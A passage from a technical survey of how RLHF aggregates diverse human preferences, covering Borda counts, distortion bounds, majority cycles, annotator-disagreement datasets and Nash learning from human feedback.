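Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count can order responses differently from average utility even when the majority favours the response with higher average utility in every pair. In the group where three annotators rank the responses $x, y, z$ and two rank them $y, z, x$, suppose the three assign utilities of 1 to $x$, 0.5 to $y$ and 0 to $z$, and the two assign 0.2 to $y$, 0.1 to $z$ and 0 to $x$. The averages are 0.60 for $x$, 0.38 for $y$ and 0.04 for $z$. The majority order is the same, but the Borda count puts $y$ first.

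Aouad and colleagues give a different condition for majority labels. If people's deviations from average utility are symmetric, so that every pattern of deviations is as common as its exact opposite, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Under this symmetry, the vote splits evenly when the averages are equal, and raising one response's average gives it the majority. Population two violates the condition because its minority feels much more strongly than its majority.

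Aouad and colleagues also calculate how much each person influences the standard fit. They assume that utilities are linear in the features and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of

$$\sum_i w_i\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $\theta_i$ contains annotator $i$'s own weights and $p_i$ is the chance that they choose the first response in a pair. Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at one half, people who choose decisively have smaller $w_i$.

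People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit. As preferences get stronger, $w_i$ shrinks only in proportion, so the product $w_i\theta_i$ levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the fit ignores these people. Compared with an annotator whose utility differences between compared responses have a standard deviation of 1, someone with the same tastes but ten times the strength has about 1.9 times the influence, and even stronger preferences can't raise this ratio above 1.93. An average of utilities would give that person ten times the influence.

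Making annotators noisier can therefore improve the ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If annotators compare all three equally often, DPO ranks the first response highest. If every difference in reward has half as much effect on their choices, DPO correctly ranks the second response highest. In the Pew survey on electric vehicles, Shirali and colleagues estimate that the answer "not at all likely" has the highest average reward, but the next answer up the scale, which no group ranked first, has the highest Borda score when all answers are compared equally often.

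### What a consistent estimate requires

Asking the same people more than once would help tell the two populations apart. If annotators in the table judged the same pair twice, with independent errors, 36% of population one would choose the blunt reply both times, compared with 51% of population two. Halpern and colleagues report that recent work shows two comparisons per annotator can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions on the model. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

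Shirali and colleagues examine how DPO could use such information. Standard DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of someone with average utilities. In population two, the average choice probability is 60%, but someone with average utilities would have a choice probability of 41%. A developer can correct part of this error if each label comes with another from the same annotator, but removing all of it takes more data. Shirali and colleagues construct a loss that converges to the right answer when every type of user labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still converge to the right answer. To use all the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average their outputs, which takes more compute and storage.

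### How large the loss can be

Suppose a developer has only anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the chosen policy. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and annotator $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')]\big).$$

The number $\eta$ is the annotators' sharpness. When $\eta$ is large, they nearly always choose the response they value more. The bounds depend on

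$$c(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. With one comparison per annotator and many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $c(\eta)$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound.

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, reward-based training selects the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most $c(\eta)^2$, which grows like $\eta^2/4$, and for large $\eta$ is at least about $\eta$, twice the optimal distortion. The paper's exact formulas give the following values.

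| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Distortion of the reward optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.00 |

The unavoidable part of the loss comes from the curvature of the logistic function. Per unit of utility, a small difference changes the choice probability more than a large one does. The factor $c(\eta)$ is the ratio of the slope at zero to the average slope from 0 to $\eta$. A rule that relies on choice frequencies can therefore overvalue many small benefits relative to a few large ones by a factor of up to $c(\eta)$.

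The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With $\eta = 4.6$, for example, 2.3% of annotators get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from $a$ and 0.01 from every other response. The minority's strong preference for $a$ balances the majority's weak preference against it, so no rule can identify $a$ from the comparisons. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others. The ratio is 2.34, but the absolute loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large distortion doesn't necessarily mean that people are much worse off.

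Collecting several comparisons from each annotator doesn't lower the bound for Borda or Nash learning, because these methods ignore which comparisons came from the same person. For the reward optimum, the factor $c(\eta)$ appears twice in the proof of the upper bound, once from comparing the Borda winner with the typical comparison response and once from comparing that winner with the best response.

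As $\eta$ grows without limit, choices become noiseless and the guarantees disappear. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that the problem can arise even when people agree. A language model that cannot distinguish between some types of question has to use the same strategy for all of them, so the questions play the role of voters. Suppose one strategy has a utility of 1 on two questions and 0 on a third, and another has 0.9 on all three. If a third strategy is best on the third question and worst on the other two, the Borda count picks the first strategy, with a total utility of 2, over the second, with 2.7. It passes over a very good compromise because that strategy ranks second on every question, even though Borda has a reputation for favouring compromises. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, any method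 can fall short of the best achievable utility by a factor that grows at least like the square root of the number of strategies.

### When training has to stay near the starting model

In practice, developers limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that reward-based training can do much worse under this limit, with distortion that can grow exponentially in $\eta$.

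The construction uses three responses. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from $c$, $1/\eta$ from $a$ and 0 from $b$, but a tiny minority gets 1 from $b$ and 0 from the others. Suppose $\eta = 10$, the minority is two annotators in 10,000, and $a$ and $b$ each make up one response in 30,000 in the comparison distribution. Almost every comparison involving $a$ or $b$ is then against $c$. Both nearly always lose, but $b$ loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it, so it gets a higher reward than $a$. If the starting model divides its probability between $a$ and $b$ and produces $c$ so rarely that training cannot make it common, training favours $b$. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.1, about 500 times that of $b$, and annotators comparing the two directly would choose $a$ 73% of the time.

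Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from annotators comparing responses very unlike those the starting model produces. For a version of the method that caps extreme rewards, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. Here $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the comparison distribution and under the starting model. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Diverse preferences alone therefore do not cause the exponential loss, and a developer can avoid it by taking comparison responses from the starting model.

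*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that, for any given $\eta$, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit if developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee whether or not the draws are independent.

### How training magnifies small gaps

The optimal policy, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, is an exponential tilting of the base policy, so training multiplies the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $e^{\beta\,[r(y)-r(y')]}$. Suppose the blunt and warm replies start out equally likely. The fitted reward gap is $\log 1.5$, so training multiplies the odds of the blunt reply by $1.5^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives the blunt reply 60% of the time, which is also the share of comparisons that reply wins. With $\beta = 10$, it gives the blunt reply 98.3% of the time. In population two, training on average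 utility instead would reduce these figures to 41% and 3%. When the fitted gap has the wrong sign, stronger optimisation therefore makes the model give the reply with lower average utility much more often.

Preference collapse is the concentration of a model's output on a few high-reward responses. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which it amplified majority views and made responses less varied. It can happen even when the reward is correct. In population one, where the blunt reply is better on average, the model gives it 98.3% of the time with $\beta = 10$, and this raises average utility. Collapse is therefore a separate problem from distortion. It matters to people who want a model's answers to reflect a range of opinion, but average utility doesn't measure this unless users themselves value variety.

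### Is average utility the right standard?

Aouad and colleagues justify the standard with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that every individual and the group rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, so equal weights need a further argument.

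Shirali and colleagues point out that choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one type's utilities changes no choices. It can, however, change which response is picked by a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off type. If type A prefers $y$ by 1 point and type B prefers $y'$ by 1 point, adding 10 to all of A's utilities makes B the worse-off type under either response, so the rule picks $y'$. Adding 10 to B's utilities instead makes it pick $y$. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. This is a reason not to infer who is worst off from choices alone. It does not show that protecting the worst-off is a bad aim, and a developer with other evidence about people's welfare could still pursue it.

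Halpern and colleagues illustrate the fairness objection with two responses. One gives everybody a utility of 2, and the other gives half the people 3 and half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first fairer. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first response (4 compared with 3 when there are two people).

A good average can also hide a poor result for a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not its subgroups. They simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and measured the results on ratings they had held back. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that can serve different groups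 different coffees. *Distortion of AI Alignment* calls high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a diverse population. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would dispute that it is necessary, since helping them may lower the average.

The opposite worry is that averages give too much weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a low-income student's need for grant information deserves extra weight, but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Restricting everyone's utilities to a scale from 0 to 1 limits this influence, but assumes that nobody has more at stake than the scale allows.

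Averaging different people's utilities also requires a common unit, which here comes from assuming that everyone's judgements are equally noisy. In population two, the 30% who almost never choose the blunt reply appear to dislike it intensely, but they might instead be unusually careful annotators with a milder dislike. If their judgements contained a fifth as much noise as the majority's, the same choices would imply a utility difference of −1.06 instead of −5.29. The average difference would then be 0.92 instead of −0.35, so the blunt reply would be better on average.

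## Do real annotators and real reward models behave this way?

### How much annotators disagree

Annotators disagree often, and much of the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

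They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which can apply to the same pair. The most common causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
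| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

People plausibly have ideal points for length and complexity. In one MultiPref example, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. An annotator who prefers a wrong answer, however, may simply have missed the mistake. The causes of disagreement are the researchers' own interpretations, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs. Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again would separate taste from inconsistency more directly.

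People also disagree more about some qualities than others. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to rate how important various qualities were from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average ratings between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. It is therefore more reasonable to assume a shared standard for factual questions than for contested ones. But these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular responses, so they are a rough guide to the choices a reward model would be trained on.

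*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring positions in a space. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. For each prompt, participants could choose a response from either end of a dimension, a balanced response or a language model's default answer. Averaged over prompts, the participants' scores formed a single cluster around the balanced position, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

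Part of that spread is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, so about 14 concerned these two dimensions. If each dimension had seven, a person who picked at random among the three value-coded responses would score 0.5 on average, the balanced position, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Random choices alone would put some people in every quadrant.

### How many dimensions?

If people's ideal points lie in a plane, only some rankings of the responses can occur. For each pair of responses, a line separates the ideal points closer to one from those closer to the other. These lines divide the plane into regions, and everyone whose ideal point is in the same region ranks the responses in the same order. Four responses create at most 18 regions, so at most 18 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. For ten responses, the limit is 916 of about 3.6 million.

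Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved that if the number of dimensions is less than both the number of people minus one and the number of options minus one, some set of rankings cannot be Euclidean. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) builds on this theorem by showing that when there are few dimensions and many people and options, almost every set of randomly generated rankings is not Euclidean.

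Real people's rankings have more structure than random ones, so we can't infer from this result how badly the model fits them. But Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis by Marc Henry and Ismael Mourifié suggesting that real voting data are inconsistent with Euclidean preferences. They also cite several works that favour adding up the differences on each axis instead of measuring straight-line distance. The budget experiment by Garg and colleagues supports this too, since people seemed to judge each item separately.

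Some reward models are built around ideal points. PAL, a framework published in 2024, treats each user's ideal point as a mixture of a few shared prototypes in a space learned from the comparisons. If such a model predicts choices well, that is evidence that people's tastes share common factors. It is weaker evidence that preferences are Euclidean in a few dimensions. A space with one dimension fewer than there are responses can reproduce any set of rankings, so the significance of a good fit depends on how many dimensions the model uses.

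Dong and colleagues report that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset. But these dimensions describe how a pretrained text model represents the options, so their number doesn't measure how many ways people's tastes differ.

### Do majority preferences form cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain if annotators' rankings are random. Suppose there are $n$ responses and at least three annotators, and every ranking is equally likely. Then

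$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of responses. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake.

A short calculation with three annotators shows why the probability rises so quickly. Three responses form a cycle only if the annotators' rankings are the three rotations of one order, as in Condorcet's example. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. If a longer list is divided into separate groups of three, random rankings make the groups independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$ when $n$ is a multiple of three. The chance of at least one cycle in the whole list is therefore at least about 44% with 30 responses and 99.7% with 300.

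Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to a case in which some responses tend to rank higher than others. Response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, which must stay between two fixed positive bounds. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. Of two responses $i$ and $j$, the first to come up is $i$ with probability

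$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with rewards $\log\lambda_i$. A single reward therefore fits the population's preferences perfectly, and cycles appear only because the annotators are a small sample of that population. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences, but in this version of the theorem that conclusion holds only for the small sample.

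A cycle among poor responses may also not affect which response comes first. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists is more relevant to that question. Liu and colleagues show that, with an odd number $m$ of annotators and $n$ responses, this chance falls roughly like $n^{-(m-1)/(m+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With three annotators, a list 100 times as long has about a tenth of the chance of containing a Condorcet winner.

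### Why the spatial model is more reassuring

In the spatial model, adding annotators usually brings a group closer to having a majority winner, because it shrinks the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. Suppose ideal points come from a round normal distribution in a plane, with standard deviation $s$ in each direction. Along any given direction, the median of $N$ ideal points is typically about $1.25s/\sqrt N$ from the centre of the distribution, which is $0.125s$ with 100 annotators and $0.0125s$ with 10,000. A circle around the centre whose radius is the largest such distance in any direction meets every median line, so the yolk cannot be larger than this circle and shrinks at about the same rate.

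The yolk's radius shrinks to zero only if all the median lines of the whole population meet at one point, as they do in a symmetric distribution. If a third of the population instead clusters tightly around each of the three ideal points in example two, the radius stays close to 1 however many annotators a developer recruits.

A small yolk makes cycles rare among randomly chosen responses. As an earlier section showed, one response can beat another only if it is at most two yolk radii further from the centre. In a cycle of three responses, therefore, no two distances from the centre can differ by more than four yolk radii. Three random responses seldom meet this condition when the yolk is small.

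The two results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about opinion. If rankings are uniformly random, we can't use someone's preference for one detailed answer over a brief one to predict how they would judge another such pair. In the spatial model, a single ideal point determines all of a person's comparisons, so they judge similar responses similarly. The results also concern different quantities. Even in the spatial model, if a group has no majority winner and a developer keeps drawing responses from the whole space, three of them will almost certainly form a cycle eventually. But adding annotators reduces the share of triples that form cycles, provided the yolk shrinks.

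The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues somewhat supports the more reassuring case, since the scores form one central cluster. But those scores average over many prompts, and people could still split into camps on a single prompt. In their example, a user writes about a loss, and some people would offer religious comfort while others would offer secular advice.

### Why measured cycle rates are hard to obtain

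To count majority cycles directly, researchers need several people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. The datasets above each lack part of this:

- MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per comparison, but each item is a single pair of responses.
- PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, which gives a ranking, but only one person rated the responses to each prompt.
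- Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues published with their survey, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. The annotators chose one favourite out of four responses, so the data don't record how they ranked the other three.

First choices alone don't determine which option would win a head-to-head comparison. If four of ten annotators choose W, three choose X and three choose Y, then W could beat both X and Y or lose to both, depending on the second choices of the six who didn't choose W.

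The available figures are therefore indirect. Liu and colleagues assigned random shares of a population to the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a majority cycle, but this is a benchmark for one arbitrary way of generating opinion. Chen and colleagues found cycles in their HelpSteer simulations, but they chose the attributes at random, so the results don't show how common cycles are. Dong and colleagues measured a loss of agreement on real preferences, which isn't a cycle rate either, because vote shares can depart from a Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle.

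### What happens when a reward model learns two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how a reward model combines conflicting labels, using the public Anthropic dataset, which is half helpfulness comparisons and half harmlessness comparisons. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, with nothing in the third model's input to show which criterion applied.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

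| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Pooling the labels produced this compromise without anyone choosing it.

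The result fits the Borda analysis but is only weak evidence for it, since many other ways of combining the two criteria would also give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%. According to the comparison of datasets by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, each prompt in this dataset has only one annotator. No pair was therefore labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the outcome depended on how the network generalised across prompts.

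Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They used these distributions to estimate how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains, and attributed the rest to hidden context. The share explained by the response was 89% for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for the mixture in one version, and 63%, 53% and 41% in another. Mixing the two kinds of labels lowered the estimate in both versions, but the versions differ too much for either to be an absolute measure of disagreement.

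### What happens when one group supplies most of the data

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) provides related evidence from simulated control tasks. In one task, most users wanted an agent to stay still and a minority wanted it to go fast, but all of them wanted it to avoid certain areas. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The learned reward ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as everyone wanted, but among safe behaviours it gave too much reward to those the majority preferred.

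Their theorem shows when one group determines the entire ranking, and its condition follows from Borda arithmetic. Suppose a group supplies a share $p$ of the data and ranks $N$ of the $T$ possible behaviours between two that users disagree about. The group then places its preferred one $N+1$ places higher. Everyone else can place the other one at most $T-1$ places higher, so the group must get its way if

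$$p(N+1) > (1-p)(T-1).$$

If the group has ten times as much data as everyone else combined, $p$ is 10/11. With at most ten behaviours, the group then decides every disputed pair, even those it ranks next to each other. With 1,000 behaviours, the condition guarantees this only for pairs that the group ranks at least 100 places apart. The experiment agrees with the theory, but its preferences came from programmed objectives rather than human labels.

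### Reward models are decisive about divisive pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs held back from training. On diverging pairs, the models favoured one response about as strongly as they did on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. The idealised theory instead predicts a reward gap of zero when annotators split evenly over the only two responses to a prompt.

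A reward model must predict from the text of a new pair how people would vote, with no direct information about how divided they are. The finding is therefore mainly about the limits of generalisation, and doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about an ideal fit to known vote shares. The practical effect for developers is much the same, because training can push a language model firmly towards one side of a question that divides people.

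A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels made more confident predictions than one trained on all the labels, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the first model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the second. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The majority labels led to more confidence because they don't record the size of the majority.

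### Missing responses limit what training can learn

Experiments by Zhang, Milli and colleagues show that it matters in practice which responses annotators compare. They sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from various language models. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

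They then trained language models towards each of the four value orientations using prompts from PRISM. The same AI judge labelled every comparison and later scored the trained models, so the criterion stayed fixed while the candidate responses changed. Models trained on ordinary samples, even samples from 21 different models, beat the original model only about half the time, while those trained on deliberately varied responses won around 70–90% of comparisons.

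This supports the point that the comparison distribution can change the outcome while preferences stay fixed. It does not directly test whether the Borda winner changes, because each run used a single criterion. The ordinary samples varied too little on that criterion for the model to learn much about it.

### Does having one label per pair rescue majority rule?

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF puts a Condorcet winner first because each pair of responses usually gets only one label. They also prove that, with one label per pair, the fitted reward reproduces the whole majority ranking whenever the labels form such a ranking. In both results, however, "majority" means the majority of recorded labels.

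The assumption is realistic for some datasets. The Anthropic dataset and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, while MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and part of Community Alignment have several. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking a labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks nine responses, that person supplies all 36 pairwise labels for the prompt, and the "Condorcet winner" is their favourite.

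The disagreement data indicate how often a single label would misrepresent a larger group. In each diverging MultiPref pair, at least two of the four annotators preferred different responses. If a developer had kept only one annotator's opinion, chosen at random, it would favour a response with no more support than its rival in at least a quarter of these pairs. Since 39% of pairs diverged, that is at least about 10% of all pairs.

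Even this much disagreement can hide a majority winner. If each label independently has a 10% chance of going against the majority, a Condorcet winner among four responses would win all three of its recorded comparisons 73% of the time. Among nine responses, it would win all eight only 43% of the time.

Real reward models also pool labels across prompts. Suppose 1,000 similar prompts each have one blunt reply, one warm reply and one label from a different annotator. If 60% of annotators prefer bluntness, about 600 labels will favour the blunt reply. A network that treats the prompts alike will fit a single reward gap to that 60% share, just as if all 1,000 people had judged the same pair. The reward therefore follows vote shares even though every prompt satisfies the one-label assumption. With more than two kinds of reply, fitting those shares again ranks the replies by Borda count.

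## What do other aggregation methods optimise instead?

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses annotators see. Several alternatives remove that dependence, or a similar one, by changing the training target, the loss or the number of scores a developer keeps.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Training then looks for the policy

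$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two policies. Each side can copy the other, so neither can guarantee more than 50%, and no policy beats $\pi^*$ on average.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965. In the cycle from example two, $q$ beats $p$, $r$ beats $q$ and $p$ beats $r$, each by two votes to one. A maximal lottery with weights $w_p$, $w_q$ and $w_r$ must win at least as often as it loses against each response. Against $p$, it wins when it draws $q$ and loses when it draws $r$, so $w_q\ge w_r$. Similarly, the condition against $q$ is $w_r\ge w_p$, and against $r$ it is $w_p\ge w_q$.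 All three weights must therefore be one third.

If the margins differ, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Munos and colleagues use such a case to argue that Nash learning reflects diversity better. In their example, the first type of person always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, $y_1$ has the highest reward, and unpenalised training produces it every time. If the first type's share rose slightly, to just over a third, training would produce $y_2$ instead. The maximal lottery gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 33.8% each and $y_3$ 32.3%, and these shares change gradually as the population changes.

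However, this variety comes from the cycle. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt reply to the warm one, the maximal lottery always selects the blunt reply. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, even if the responses below it form a cycle.

### What the lottery still depends on

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted vote share for a pair doesn't depend on how often annotators compared it. In example one, Nash learning therefore selects 0 regardless of whether the developer trims the range or how many dimensions the responses vary in. In the cycle, showing annotators $r$ more often changes which response has the highest reward, but the lottery still gives each response a one-third chance. In practice, predictions are still less accurate for rarely compared pairs.

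Adding a near-duplicate response can change the lottery. If we add $r'$ = (0, 1.99) to the cycle, next to $r$ = (0, 2), annotators A and B prefer $r'$ to $r$, and the two responses get the same votes against $p$ and $q$. The whole of $r$'s one-third probability therefore moves to $r'$. This happens however small the gap between them, because noiseless annotators always pick the response closer to them. The survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that exact copies, by contrast, do no harm. Procaccia and colleagues require a robust method to keep every existing response's reward nearly unchanged when someone adds a close copy. The lottery fails the same standard applied to probabilities, although here $r$ and $r'$ together still have a probability of one third.

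Randomising also gives all three annotators responses that are further from their ideal points, on average, than one fixed response would be. The average of $p$, $q$ and $r$ is the response (1, 1.17), which is 1.54 units from A's ideal point, while a random draw from the lottery is 1.83 units away on average. The corresponding distances are 3.22 and 3.32 for B, and 2.09 and 2.22 for C. But $p$ beats this fixed response by two votes to one, so adding it to the list would only give it the one-third probability that $r$ had.

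### Does the lottery stay inside the uncovered set?

McKelvey argued in 1986 that when two parties in an election randomise over positions in a policy space, they choose only uncovered positions. Banks and colleagues report that this was proved in 2002. The theorem assumes that the parties care only about their chance of winning, so a one-vote victory is worth as much to them as a landslide.

The argument is short when there are no ties. Suppose $x$ covers $y$, and an equilibrium lottery gives $y$ some weight. Then $y$ must break even against the lottery. But $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against every response and better against $y$ itself, so $x$ would beat the lottery on average, which is impossible in equilibrium.

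Nash learning uses vote shares, and the argument then fails because covering says nothing about the size of a victory. Take eleven annotators and four responses:

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | $d, b, c, a$ |
| 3 | $a, b, c, d$ |
| 3 | $c, a, d, b$ |

Response $a$ covers $d$, because $a$ beats both $d$ and $b$, and $b$ is the only response that $d$ beats. If only wins count, the lottery gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ one third each. If vote shares count, it gives $c$ and $d$ 5/11 each, $b$ 1/11 and $a$ nothing. Response $d$ does well here because it beats $b$ by eight votes to three, while $a$ beats $b$ by only six to five. This can happen even with Euclidean preferences, since four points in three dimensions can produce any set of rankings.

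A developer who wants the guarantee can train the preference model on the majority's choice for each pair. If every point in the space is available and an equilibrium exists, the equilibrium's weight then lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Training on vote shares gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the lottery never includes a response if everyone prefers another one on the list.

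### Nash learning in practice

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium is unique and satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

This is the formula for reward-based training with $\beta=1/\tau$, except that the reward is the response's win rate against the model's own output. That win rate is a Borda score whose comparison distribution is the trained model. The developer no longer chooses that distribution but still chooses $\tau$. If the blunt and warm replies start out equally likely, the model gives the blunt one 73% of the time with $\tau=0.1$ and almost always with $\tau=0.01$.

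Retraining a model repeatedly against its latest version may never reach this equilibrium. The earlier analysis of on-policy data implies that the simplest version of this process does not settle in the cycle among $p$, $q$ and $r$ if $\tau$ is below about 0.096. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the starting model. They prove that after $T$ rounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.05$, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 320,000 rounds, though convergence may be faster.

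Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD version to a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The figure was 48.9% for a version trained only against itself and 14.8% for one trained only against the fixed starting model. They say that the experiment cannot establish which approach is better, because the RLHF model relied on a reward model and the others on a preference model, and these may differ in quality.

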